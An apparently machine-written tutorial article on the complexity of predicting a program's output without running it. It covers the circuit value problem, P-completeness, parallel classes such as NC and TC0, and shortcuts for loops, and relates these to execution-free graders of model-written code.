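# Predicting and Checking What a Program Does Without Running It: Circuit Value, Execution Traces and Code Graders

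## What does it mean to check a program's behaviour without running it?

Predicting a program's behaviour means saying what the program will do on some input without executing it on a machine. Programmers do this whenever they review each other's code, and developers of AI systems now ask language models to do it when they grade code that other models have written. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources it takes to solve them, has a fairly exact account of how hard the task is in general. The account depends on a difference between how much computing a program does and how much of that computing has to happen in sequence. A small function in the language Python is enough to show it:

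```python
def f(xs, m):
    s = 1
    for x in xs:
        s = (s * s + x) % m
    return s
```

The function starts with s = 1. For each number in the list `xs`, it squares s, adds the number, and sets s to the remainder after dividing by m. An example call is `f([3, 5, 2], 11)`.

### Output, trace and correctness

A grader (any person or program that has to judge this code) may face three different questions about it.

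The call returns 3. The first step gives 1 + 3 = 4. The second gives 16 + 5 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 10. The third gives 100 + 2 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 3.

Checking a program's behaviour without running it can mean deciding whether a claimed execution trace is genuine. An execution trace is a record of a run, and it is complete if it gives every step and every value read or written. For this call, the main part of the trace is the sequence of values of s, which is 1, 4, 10, 3. If a claimed trace gives 1, 4, 9, 6 instead, its last step is correct, because 81 + 2 leaves a remainder of 6. But the step before it is wrong, because 16 + 5 leaves a remainder of 10, not 9, so the trace is not genuine. A checker can find this error by testing whether each value follows from the one before it.

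The five lines of code are not enough to determine whether the function does what was asked, because they don't include the request. Suppose the request was for a checksum that changes whenever two different neighbouring numbers in the list trade places. The function does this on the example, where the original order gave 3 and `f([5, 3, 2], 11)` returns 5. But `f([3, 7], 11)` and `f([7, 3], 11)` both return 1. A grader could therefore predict the output of the original call correctly and confirm its trace line by line, even though the program is faulty.

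Questions about output and trace concern one fixed run, so anyone can settle them by running the program. (If the run might never end, a limit on the number of steps ensures a definite answer.) Correctness needs a specification, a statement of what the program should do, which usually covers far more inputs than anyone could try. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) points out that it is undecidable in general whether two programs behave identically on all valid inputs, meaning that no algorithm gets the answer right for every pair. It adds that real code often lacks a formal specification and that developers make assumptions they never write down, such as that a field for the year contains only positive integers. The paper therefore compares patches, which are sets of edits to existing code, and counts two as equivalent if the project's tests pass and fail identically under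 both. This replaces correctness with a finite number of fixed runs, so in practice a question about correctness often becomes a question about output, with the tests standing in for the specification. But an incorrect program can still pass the tests, as `f` would if the test suite only swapped the 3 and the 5.

### Total work and depth

The hand calculation above still counts as running the program, because it followed the same steps with a pencil instead of a processor. A language model that writes out every value of s is also running the program, more slowly and with more chances of error. The useful question is whether there is a shortcut, a different computation that gives the same output with much less depth or work than the program as written.

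Total work is the number of elementary operations, whether they happen in sequence or in parallel. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, even with unlimited parallel processors. A loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a shortcut in total work, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,500 in three operations. A shortcut in depth reduces the number of sequential steps by doing more of the work at once, and it may leave total work unchanged or even raise it.

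A single worker adding up 1,000 arbitrary numbers must do 999 additions, one after another. With enough workers, the numbers can be added in pairs, which reduces them to 500 sums, then 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. This still takes 999 additions, but only ten rounds. Deibel (2012), in *CSE 332 Data Abstractions*, a University of Washington lecture course that uses the word "span" for depth, notes that having more workers than half the length of the list doesn't help further, since each worker takes two numbers. With only 100 workers, the same scheme needs 17 steps.

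The other task is to run `f` on a list of 1,000 numbers with a modulus m that is 300 digits long. Each update squares the result of the last one, so update 500 can't begin until update 499 is finished. The dependency depth is the longest chain of operations in a run, as the program is written, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Here it is 1,000 updates, and a million workers would take as long as one.

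Dependency depth is a property of the program as written, and another program may compute the same result with less depth. Like `f`, a loop that produces running totals is serial, because each total is the previous total plus one more number. Deibel acknowledges that the loop is sequential but gives a parallel algorithm for the same task, due to Ladner and Fischer. It makes two passes over a tree. The upward pass adds neighbouring blocks, and the downward pass gives each block the sum of everything to its left. For 1,000 numbers, this takes about 20 rounds but roughly twice as many additions as the loop.

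Even `f` has a shortcut when m is small. With m = 11, the variable s can take only 11 values, so each update can be written as a table with 11 entries that gives the new s for every possible old one. Merging two neighbouring tables produces one that covers both updates, and doesn't require knowing s. Ten rounds of merging reduce a thousand tables to one, and a single lookup then gives the output. Total work goes up, because every merge takes 11 lookups, but depth falls from 1,000 to about a dozen.

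With a 300-digit modulus, each table would have around 10^300 entries. Merging the formulas instead of the tables doesn't help, because the degree of the resulting polynomial in s doubles with each update, reaching 4 after two updates, 1,024 after ten and 2^1000 after a thousand. Nobody knows a general shortcut for this case or has proved that none exists. The lack of a proof comes from the limits of what theorists can show about the classes below.

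### Circuits and the classes P, NC, AC0 and TC0

To make depth exact, theorists use circuits. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier gates or from the input bits. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from input to output, and the number of gates measures its total work. A single addition in the examples above would take many gates. Each circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists normally require that some very weak computation can print the circuit for any given length, so that the designer can't hide answers in the wiring.

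P is the class of yes/no problems that can be solved in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2^n. Predicting a program's output can be split into yes/no problems by asking about one bit at a time, such as whether the seventh bit is a 1. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, call a problem feasible if it can be solved within a polynomial bound, though they admit that this criterion is simple.

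NC is the class of problems solvable in polylogarithmic depth, meaning some fixed power of log n, with polynomially many parallel workers. For a million items, log n is about 20 and its square about 400, far fewer than a million sequential steps. Greenlaw and colleagues use sorting as an example. Each pair of items gets its own worker, so all the comparisons happen in one round. Then, for each item, a tree of additions like the one above counts how many others that item exceeds, which gives its place in the sorted list. This takes a million comparisons for 1,000 items, compared with about 10,000 for an ordinary sort, but finishes in about a dozen rounds.

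AC0 and TC0 are classes of problems solvable by even shallower circuits. These circuits have polynomial size and constant depth, so the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Their gates can take any number of inputs, because with two-input gates, each output of a fixed-depth circuit could depend on only a fixed number of input bits. AC0 circuits can add two long binary numbers. TC0 circuits can also use gates that test whether most of their inputs are ones, which lets them multiply, divide, sort, or add up a whole list of numbers. Theorists often use TC0 to model neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

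Each class sits inside the next:

AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC ⊆ P

TC0 contains AC0 because it allows the same gates plus majority gates. NC contains TC0 because a majority gate with many inputs can be built as a shallow tree of ordinary gates. P contains NC because one machine can simulate polynomially many processors one after another and still finish in polynomial time.

Of the gaps between these classes, researchers have directly proved only the one between AC0 and TC0. Ajtai in 1983, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser independently in 1984, showed that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Håstad showed in 1987 that a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs exponentially many gates to compute it. TC0 circuits can compute parity with far fewer, so AC0 is smaller than TC0, and therefore also smaller than NC and P. Most researchers believe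 that TC0 is smaller than NC and that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, in which case a constant number of layers would be enough for every problem in P. Nobody can show that `f` with a large modulus has no shallow method, because such a proof would separate NC from P.

When they lack a proof, theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction translates every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so any method for B also solves A. For example, majority, the problem of deciding whether most of an odd number of bits are 1, reduces to sorting, because the middle bit of the sorted list is the answer. AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so they cannot sort either.

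The translation from A to B must be computationally weak for the comparison to be useful. If it could use the full power of P, it could solve the instance of A and output a prepared instance of B with the same answer, so nearly all problems in P would count as equally hard. For questions about depth, the translation is therefore limited to logarithmic memory or a shallow circuit. A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P reduces to it in this weak sense. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to decide whether a given circuit's output gate is 1 on given input bits. A shallow method for any P-complete problem would put all of P inside NC.

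### Why graders of model-written code care

Anyone who trains or uses a coding model needs to grade many of its attempts. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (SWE stands for software engineering), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) drew 16 attempts from a model at each of 500 programming problems, then had to pick the best attempt at each. This meant grading up to 8,000 patches for one model in one experiment. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, also requires this kind of grading repeatedly.

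An execution-based grader runs the code, usually against tests, and judges it by the result. This requires an environment in which the code can run. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes a system that automates the setup, which involves choosing a base image (a stored operating system with some software on it), writing a script that installs everything the project depends on, working out how to start the tests, launching a container, and repairing whatever breaks during the build. The code should also be isolated, since it is the untested output of a model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends cutting off the network unless the task names a specific address, capturing all output and the exit status, and disposing of the environment after the verdict. Running the tests also takes time.

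An execution-free grader, usually a language model, judges code by reading it. *SWE-RM* (2025) likewise divides the graders in use into unit tests and models that score code. Reading is attractive mostly because it avoids installing the program and running tests, but the model then has to compute for itself what the run would have shown. Ugare and Chandra let their grader search a whole repository without installing its dependencies or permitting it to run the code, and they present the method as a way to get training feedback with fewer resources. Raghavendra and colleagues also consider reading the lighter option, but they warn that it can be less reliable and that surface features such as style can sway the grader.

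## Why is evaluating a circuit as hard as any polynomial-time problem?

The circuit value problem (CVP) is to determine whether a given circuit outputs 1 on given input bits. It is a simplified version of predicting a program's output. Proving that CVP is P-complete requires showing that it is in P and that every other problem in P can be translated into it.

### Evaluating a circuit gate by gate

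The circuit below has three input bits and six gates. It computes the carry from adding those bits, so it outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1.

| Gate | Rule | Value for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | a OR b | 1 |
| g2 | a AND b | 0 |
| g3 | NOT g2 | 1 |
| g4 | g1 AND g3 | 1 |
| g5 | g4 AND c | 1 |
| g6 (output) | g5 OR g2 | 1 |

One pass down the table is enough, because each gate comes after the gates that feed it. A circuit's gates may be listed in any order, so a program may have to sort them. It can do this as it evaluates them, by counting each gate's inputs that don't have a value yet and evaluating the gate when its count reaches zero. Each wire lowers one count once, so on an ordinary computer the sorting and evaluating together take time proportional to the size of the circuit, which puts CVP in P.

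Parallel workers don't help this method much. In the example, g1 and g2 can go in the same round, but every later gate has to wait for the one before it, so six gates take five rounds. A circuit with a million gates can have a depth close to a million. Greenlaw and colleagues show that CVP stays P-complete even when the gates arrive already in order, so the difficulty doesn't come from sorting them.

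### Writing a run as a table

Richard Ladner proved the second part in 1975. The problems in P have little in common except that each has a machine that solves it in polynomially many steps. Ladner's translation therefore starts from the machine, whatever problem it solves.

The machine in the proof is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that sits on one cell. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which state comes next, and whether the head moves one cell left or right or stays where it is. A Turing machine is slower than a real computer, but only by a polynomial factor, so P contains the same problems for both.

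As an example, take a machine that decides whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It starts on the first cell in state E (even so far). At each step it replaces the bit under the head with 0, switches between states E and O (odd so far) if that bit was a 1, and moves right. At the first blank cell it writes 1 if it is in state O and 0 if it is in state E, then halts in state H. This is its run on 1011, with □ for a blank and the state written beside the symbol under the head:

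| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | □ | □ |
| 1 | 0 | O0 | 1 | 1 | □ | □ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | O1 | 1 | □ | □ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | E1 | □ | □ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | O□ | □ |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | H1 | □ |

The table is a complete execution trace, and its layout also makes a claimed run easy to check. The proof depends on one property of it: the content of any cell follows from just three cells in the row above, namely the same cell and its two neighbours. Here is the window for cell 4 at step 3:

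```
            cell 3    cell 4    cell 5
step 2        O1        1         □
                \       |       /
step 3                  E1
```

At step 2 the head is on cell 3 in state O and reads a 1. The machine writes 0, switches to state E and moves right, so at step 3 cell 4 still contains its 1 but has the head on it in state E. The window for cell 3 contains 0, O1 and 1 at step 2, and cell 3 becomes 0 at step 3 because the head has overwritten the 1 and left. If none of the three cells has the head, the middle one can't change. Three cells are always enough to determine the middle cell's next value, because the head moves at most one cell per step. Kabanets (2017) calls this the locality property in *CMPT 407*, a set of lecture notes on complexity theory.

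### Turning the table into a circuit

Gates work on bits, so each cell needs a code in bits. Greenlaw and colleagues use one bit for each possible symbol, one for each possible state, and one that is 1 when the head is somewhere else. The example machine has three symbols and three states, which makes seven bits per cell. Each of the seven is a fixed function of the bits in the three cells above. The bit for "the head is here in state E" in cell j, for instance, is:

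(E AND 0 in cell j − 1) OR (O AND 1 in cell j − 1)

These are the only two ways for the head to arrive in state E, since it always comes from the left. In the window above, cell 3 has state O and symbol 1, so the second bracket is 1 and cell 4 gets state E. The other six bits have similar formulas. Greenlaw and colleagues calculate that the circuit for one cell of a machine this size needs at most 47 gates, some with more than two inputs. The number of gates per cell doesn't depend on how long the machine runs.

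The machine follows the same rules in every cell and at every step, so copies of one small circuit can compute the whole table. In *A P-Complete Problem*, Umans draws these copies as rows of boxes marked STEP, each taking its inputs from three boxes in the row above. The top row comes directly from the machine's input, and cells beyond the edges count as permanently blank. If the machine halts early, the remaining rows repeat its final state. The circuit's output is the bit in the last row that records whether the machine's answer cell contains a 1, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the machine answers yes. The construction doesn't depend on what the machine computes, so it works for every problem in P.

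In T steps, the head can reach at most T + 1 cells, so the table needs T(T + 1) boxes. The five-step run above takes 30 boxes and 1,410 gates. A run of 1,000 steps takes about a million boxes and 47 million gates. If T is polynomial in the input length, so is T², which is small enough for the hardness proof. Most of the boxes only copy a cell that the head is nowhere near, and Kabanets describes a way to leave them out by first rebuilding the machine so that its head follows the same path on all inputs of a given length. This lengthens the run to about T log T steps, but each row then needs boxes at only a few cells.

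Each row of the circuit takes its values from the row before, so the circuit's depth grows in proportion to T and the serial part of the run gets no shorter.

### Why the translation needs so little memory

John Savage had already shown in 1972 that a circuit with about T² gates can reproduce T steps of a Turing machine. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, Ladner's proof depended on the observation that a program can write this circuit down using only logarithmic memory. The program goes through the rows, the cells in each row, and the gates in each box, printing each gate with the names of the gates that feed it. It only needs to store its current position. For a run of 1,000 steps, that takes 10 bits for the row, 10 for the cell and 6 for the gate, plus a little scratch space for arithmetic. The input and the printed circuit don't count towards the memory, because the program can only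 read the input and only write the circuit.

The program prints the same boxes and wires for every input of a given length, changing only the bits in the top row, and it never computes what the machine will do.

A translator that could run any polynomial-time computation could solve the instance itself. Greenlaw and colleagues point out that every problem in P would then reduce even to the trivial problem of deciding whether a string is "1", which would make that problem P-complete. The same would be true of every other problem in P except the one whose answer is always yes and the one whose answer is always no, because the translator must have both a yes instance and a no instance to output.

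As far as anyone knows, a translation limited to logarithmic memory can't solve every problem in P by itself. If a program could evaluate every circuit in logarithmic memory, then logarithmic memory would be enough for every problem in P. Allan Borodin showed that any computation in logarithmic memory has polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)², so a shallow method for CVP would stay shallow with the translation added in front.

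These reductions can also be chained, even though the first translation's output may be far too long to store in logarithmic memory. In *Logspace reductions and completeness*, Hansen and Jensen (2010) avoid storing it by running the first translation again from the start whenever the second needs a symbol, until it produces that symbol. This takes a lot of time but very little memory. Because reductions can be chained, a researcher can show that another problem in P is P-complete by translating CVP into it, without going back to Turing machines. A circuit is much easier to rewrite as something else, such as a program with one assignment per gate.

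### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

Real instances may be simpler than arbitrary circuits, so it matters which restrictions make CVP easier. Fixing everything about the circuit except its size does not make it easier. The table construction works for a universal machine, which reads another machine's rules as part of its input and simulates that machine. Greenlaw and colleagues point out that this yields a grid of boxes in which only the size varies, and evaluating that grid is still P-complete.

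Evaluating a circuit is still P-complete without NOT gates, as Leslie Goldschlager showed in 1977. A circuit with only AND and OR gates is called monotone, because changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Goldschlager's proof pairs every wire with a second wire that carries the opposite bit. In the carry circuit, g2 = a AND b is paired with (NOT a) OR (NOT b), which is 1 exactly when g2 is 0. Swapping these two wires then replaces the gate g3 = NOT g2. The new circuit has at most twice as many gates, and the translator supplies the opposites of the input bits.

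Goldschlager also proved that evaluating planar circuits, which can be drawn on a flat page without crossing wires, is P-complete. His method replaces each crossing with a small planar circuit made of three exclusive ors (XORs). An XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the crossing wires carry x and y, the first XOR computes z = x XOR y. The other two compute x XOR z, which equals y, and y XOR z, which equals x, so the bits have switched sides. Each XOR takes six ordinary gates, so each crossing takes 18.

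Circuits that are both monotone and planar, however, can be evaluated by fast parallel methods. The two constructions can't be combined to prove these circuits hard, because removing a NOT gate makes two wires cross, and removing a crossing takes NOT gates. One reason these circuits are easier is that, when they are drawn in layers with all the inputs in the first, the 1s in each layer form blocks that can't split. From one layer to the next, a block can grow, shrink, merge with another or vanish, but it can't break in two because an AND or OR gate whose inputs are all 1 always gives 1.

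Limaye, Mahajan and Sarma (2006), in *Evaluating Monotone Circuits on Cylinders, Planes and Tori*, credit the first general methods to Delcher and Kosaraju, with depth about (log n)⁴, and independently to Yang, with depth about (log n)³. Limaye and colleagues show that Yang's method needs depth of only about (log n)² if OR gates can take any number of inputs. They get the same bound for monotone circuits drawn without crossings on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the drawing is given with the circuit.

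### Formulas and the reuse of results

A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds at most one other gate, though input bits may appear in several places. The carry circuit isn't a formula, because both g3 and g6 use g2. Written as a formula, it needs a second copy of a AND b, and so has seven gates:

(((a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)) AND c) OR (a AND b)

Even very deep formulas can be evaluated quickly in parallel. Philip Spira showed in 1971 that any formula of size n has an equivalent formula with depth proportional to log n and size at most about n². His method cuts the formula at a gate v that has between a third and two thirds of the formula below it. One group of processors evaluates the part below v while a second evaluates the rest as if v were 0 and a third evaluates it as if v were 1. Once v is known, the matching result is used. Each group cuts its own part again in the same way.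 The parts shrink by at least a third each time, so about 35 rounds of cutting are enough for a formula with a million gates.

Finding good places to cut also takes time. According to *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990), direct versions of Spira's method seemed to need depth (log n)² for the rebuilding alone, and methods from the mid-1980s reduced the total depth to log n times log log n. Buss reduced this to log n in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (1987). That is the best possible up to a constant factor, because gates with two inputs need at least depth log n to combine n bits.

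Spira's cut works because the gates below v serve only v, so they come away cleanly. In a general circuit, those gates may also feed gates elsewhere, so both parts still need them and the parts may hardly shrink. Copying the shared gates turns the circuit into a formula, but it can be enormous. Consider a circuit that computes the parity of 30 bits by updating a running value p with each new bit x:

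new p = (p OR x) AND NOT (p AND x)

Each update has four gates and uses the old p twice. The 29 updates take 116 gates as a circuit but over two billion as a formula, because a formula needs a separate copy of the old p for each use, so every update more than doubles its size. A formula for the function `f` with its 300-digit modulus grows in the same way, because `f` multiplies s by itself at every update.

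Parity has a shortcut, because combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, gives a formula with fewer than 1,400 gates. Any circuit made only of XOR and NOT gates also has a shortcut, however much it reuses its results, because the output depends only on whether the number of paths from each 1-input to the output is odd or even, and on the number of NOTs on those paths. Greenlaw and colleagues report that circuits made only of AND gates, or only of OR gates, are also exceptions. When a circuit has both AND and OR gates, reusing results is enough to make CVP P-complete.

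Nobody knows whether every polynomial-size circuit has an equivalent polynomial-size formula. If every such circuit does, Spira's method can rebuild each formula with logarithmic depth. Conversely, a circuit of depth d with two-input gates unfolds into a formula with fewer than 2^d gates, which is polynomial when d is proportional to log n. So asking whether reuse of gate outputs can always be removed with only polynomial growth in size is the same as asking whether every problem in P has circuits of logarithmic depth.

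## Which programs inherit this hardness, and which escape it?

Anyone can turn a circuit into a program by writing each gate as an assignment. In Python, the carry circuit becomes:

```python
def carry(a, b, c):
    g1 = a or b
    g2 = a and b
    g3 = not g2
    g4 = g1 and g3
    g5 = g4 and c
    g6 = g5 or g2
    return g6
```

The call `carry(True, False, True)` returns True, matching the circuit. A translator from circuits to such code prints one line per gate, so it needs only logarithmic memory. It can start from circuits whose gates are already in order, since evaluating those is also P-complete. Every problem in P therefore reduces to predicting the output of code that has no loops, recursion or arithmetic. Programmers call this straight-line code because it executes each line once, from top to bottom.

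Output prediction is therefore P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in P, whether or not it is in P. For straight-line code on True and False, it is in P, because a run takes one step per line. That bound would not hold for code with arithmetic, because numbers can grow too long to compute in one step per line. If x starts at 2, forty lines of `x = x * x` produce a number with more than a trillion binary digits.

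Restrictions on circuits have the same effect on code. Prediction remains P-complete without `not`, as shown by Goldschlager's method of pairing each wire with its opposite. But code that reads each computed variable at most once is a formula, which a parallel method can evaluate in logarithmic depth.

### Loops and a step limit

A loop of two or three lines can run for a million steps, which would take a million lines of straight-line code. To cover loops, theorists use the bounded simulation problem. Given a program, an input, a step limit T and a claimed output bit, the task is to decide whether the program stops within T steps and outputs that bit. A step here is an operation on a few bits, so multiplying two huge numbers counts as many steps. Without the limit, the problem would be undecidable, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever stops.

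The difficulty depends on how the step limit T is written. In unary, a limit of 1,000 is a string of 1,000 ones, so the question has at least as many symbols as the run has steps. An interpreter can then follow the program step by step in time polynomial in the length of the question, which puts the problem in P.

Checking a claim about what a program outputs within a given number of steps is also P-complete when the step limit is written as a string of ones, and the proof is shorter than the one for circuits. Any problem in P has a program M that answers it within p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is a fixed polynomial. The reduction turns an instance x into M, x, a string of p(n) ones and the claim that the output is 1. Greenlaw and colleagues, who call the Turing machine version the Generic Machine Simulation Problem, show that a constant-depth circuit can compute this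 reduction, because M is the same for every x and the number of ones depends only on the length of x.

If the step limit is written in binary, a limit of a million takes 20 digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps allowed. The interpreter may therefore need exponentially many steps in the length of the question. The problem becomes complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p. The translation is the same as before, except that it writes the limit 2^p(n) as a 1 followed by p(n) zeros. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that machines can solve more problems when given more time, so EXP is larger than P. This means the binary version has no polynomial-time method, whereas nobody has proved that the unary version lacks a shallow one.

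Some short Python programs run for a very long time, such as a loop over `range(10**15)`, and the binary version models these better. The unary version is a better fit for a test that has to finish on a real machine, because it measures difficulty relative to the length of the run.

### One fixed program can be hard enough

Predicting a program's output can remain hard even after a grader has studied its code at length. One example is an interpreter, the programmer's version of the universal machine. Predicting its output on a given program, input and unary step limit is the bounded simulation problem, so it is P-complete even though the interpreter's code never changes.

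Greenlaw and colleagues pointed out that this also applies to interpreters for C, Fortran or Lisp. A shallow method for the problem would be an interpreter that runs arbitrary programs in a highly parallel way. They thought such an interpreter was unlikely, partly because the parallelizing compilers of 1995 usually made programs only 5 to 10 times faster, and 50 times at best.

Much smaller programs are just as hard. This one takes a number and replaces it with its remainder after dividing by each number in a list:

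```python
def g(a, bs):
    for b in bs:
        a = a % b
    return a
```

Karloff and Ruzzo proved that deciding whether the result is 0 is P-complete. Their translation stores the bits on a circuit's wires as binary digits of a. It uses only NAND gates, which give 0 if both inputs are 1 and give 1 otherwise, and it turns each gate into two divisions. For example, two NAND gates in a row can compute x AND y, and the translation gives this call:

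`g(16*x + 8*y + 7, [30, 8, 7, 2])`

If x and y are both 1, a starts at 31, and the remainders are 1, 1, 1 and 1. If x is 1 and y is 0, a starts at 23, and the remainders are 23, 7, 0 and 0. Dividing by 30 carries out the first gate. Only 31 is large enough to be changed by this step, which subtracts 30 and so clears the two binary digits that hold the gate's output. Dividing by 8 then removes the digits that are no longer needed. Dividing by 7 and then by 2 does the same for the second gate. A circuit with a thousand gates needs a starting number of about 2,000 binary digits and a list of 2,000 divisors.

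The difficulty also depends on what a and the divisors are. If they are polynomials in one variable with coefficients from a field such as the rationals, the same question is in NC.

Another small example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours. If a cell and its two neighbours contain a, b and c from left to right, the middle cell becomes:

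(b OR c) AND NOT (a AND b AND c)

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, and concludes that predicting a cell requires simulating every step. That doesn't follow from imitation alone, because the imitation could take exponentially more steps than the original machine. Neary and Woods showed in 2006 that polynomially many steps are enough, which makes prediction P-complete. The conclusion that no shallow method exists still depends on NC being smaller than P.

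Everyday software can be hard to predict in the same way. De Agostino showed that it is P-complete to decide whether a given string enters the dictionary that a version of Lempel-Ziv compression builds while compressing a file.

### Programs with few possible states

A program's state is everything that determines what it does next, including the values of its variables and its position in the code. If a program has only S possible states, a table with S entries can describe one step, like the tables for `f` with a modulus of 11. Looking up each entry's result in the same table gives a table for two steps, and repeating this gives four, then eight:

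```python
def jump(table, k):
    for _ in range(k):
        table = [table[t] for t in table]
    return table
```

After k squarings, the table covers 2^k steps, so a program with 1,000 states that runs for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps needs 20 squarings. Each squaring takes 1,000 lookups, which can all happen at once. The total is 20,000 lookups, far fewer than the number of steps, so the shortcut reduces work as well as depth.

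The method also works when the number of steps isn't a power of two. For a run of exactly 1,000,000 steps, 19 squarings give tables for every power of two up to 524,288. Seven of these powers add up to 1,000,000, so seven lookups take the starting state to the final one.

The saving in work disappears if the program reads a new piece of input at each step, because the steps then have different tables, as they did in `f`. Merging 2^20 different tables in pairs still takes 20 rounds, but uses about a billion lookups to replace a million steps.

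The table method also covers programs whose memory grows logarithmically with the input length n. A memory of M bits has 2^M possible values, so a memory of 3 log n bits has n³, and a table with one entry for each is still polynomial in size. The program can reread its input any number of times, provided that the state includes its reading position. Each merge takes depth proportional to log n, because a lookup selects one entry from polynomially many, and there are about log n rounds of merging. The total depth is therefore proportional to (log n)², as Borodin found for computations in logarithmic memory.

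Greenlaw and colleagues describe the same idea without tables, in a form similar to Spira's method for formulas. One group of processors simulates the first half of the run while others simulate the second half from every state the program might be in at the midpoint.

The method becomes useless at modest memory sizes. A program with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, but one with 64 bits, the size of an ordinary integer on a modern computer, needs a table with 2^64 entries. At eight bytes each, the table would take up about 148 million terabytes. In complexity theory, 64 bits is still a constant, so a result about constant memory is no practical help with a program like this.

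### Loops that work like a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once, from start to end. Many ordinary loops work this way. For example, a loop that marks which commas in a line of text are inside quotation marks needs only two states, inside and outside. The transition table for a quotation mark swaps the two states, and the table for any other character leaves them unchanged.

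The number of states is fixed, so each merge takes constant depth and the whole prediction takes depth proportional to log n. Ladner and Fischer's algorithm, used earlier for running totals, also gives the state at every character, so it predicts the marks on all the commas together.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example that looks more like a normal program. It starts with a list of five values and swaps two of them on each line, as in `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`. The list has 120 possible arrangements, but a five-entry table showing where each position's value goes is enough to describe each line. Merging neighboring tables in pairs reduces a thousand swaps to a single table in ten rounds.

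Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can solve. NC1 lies between TC0 and NC. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most researchers believe, no constant-depth method can predict the result of these rearrangements for programs of every length. The parity machine from the circuit proof is also a finite automaton, but TC0 circuits can predict its output because they can compute parity.

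### Loops with linear updates

A large memory does not rule out a shortcut if the updates have a simple form. In this version of `f`, the update multiplies s by 3 instead of squaring it:

```python
def h(xs, m):
    s = 1
    for x in xs:
        s = (3 * s + x) % m
    return s
```

An update of the form s → as + b is linear in s. Following it with s → cs + d gives s → (ca)s + (cb + d), which has the same form, so any number of updates merge into one pair of coefficients. For `h([3, 5, 2], 11)`, the three updates merge into 27s + 44. With s = 1 this is 71, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11, the same result as running the loop. If m has 300 digits, both coefficients have at most 300 digits when reduced mod m, so the merged formula doesn't grow as it did in `f`. Ten rounds of pairwise merging cover a thousand updates.

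If the loop updates several variables, the coefficients form a matrix, and merging two updates means multiplying two matrices. A matrix can be far smaller than a table. For example, one of the xorshift random number generators Marsaglia published in 2003 updates a 64-bit state using only shifts and XORs, which are linear operations on bits. A table for one step would need 2^64 entries, but a 64-by-64 matrix of bits takes 512 bytes. Squaring the matrix 20 times gives the effect of 2^20 steps.

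Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours, has an even better shortcut. After 2^20 steps, a cell contains the XOR of two starting cells, the ones 2^20 places to its left and right. Rule 90 is linear, unlike Rule 110, although the two rules are about equally short.

Designers of language models have used this property. A recurrent neural network is a loop that updates a stored list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in its input. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that older designs used nonlinear updates, while many recent ones use linear updates so that computers can process long texts in parallel. Merrill and colleagues prove that circuits only slightly deeper than log n can simulate the linear networks.

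The coefficients may depend on the input in complicated ways, but not on the current state. The program `g` breaks this rule. In the example above, `a % 30` subtracts either 30 or nothing. Each update is linear on its own, but the value of `a` determines which one happens, and this dependence lets the loop imitate a gate.

### Linear equations and linear programming

Some machine-learning papers call solving linear equations P-complete, which would be surprising if matrices are easy to handle in parallel. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) lists "find x s.t. Ax = b" among the problems that transformers, the networks behind most language models, cannot solve exactly. It gives P-completeness as the reason, citing Greenlaw and colleagues. Merrill and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2024 paper.

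Solving ordinary linear equations over the rational numbers is in NC, so the claim that it is P-complete is wrong unless NC equals P. When a system has exactly one solution, Cramer's rule gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants, and Csanky showed in 1976 that circuits of depth about (log n)² can compute determinants. Handling systems with no solution or many solutions is in NC too.

The problem Greenlaw and colleagues list as "Linear Equalities" also requires that no component of x be negative. This condition makes it a form of linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming is P-complete, even if the question is only whether a solution exists.

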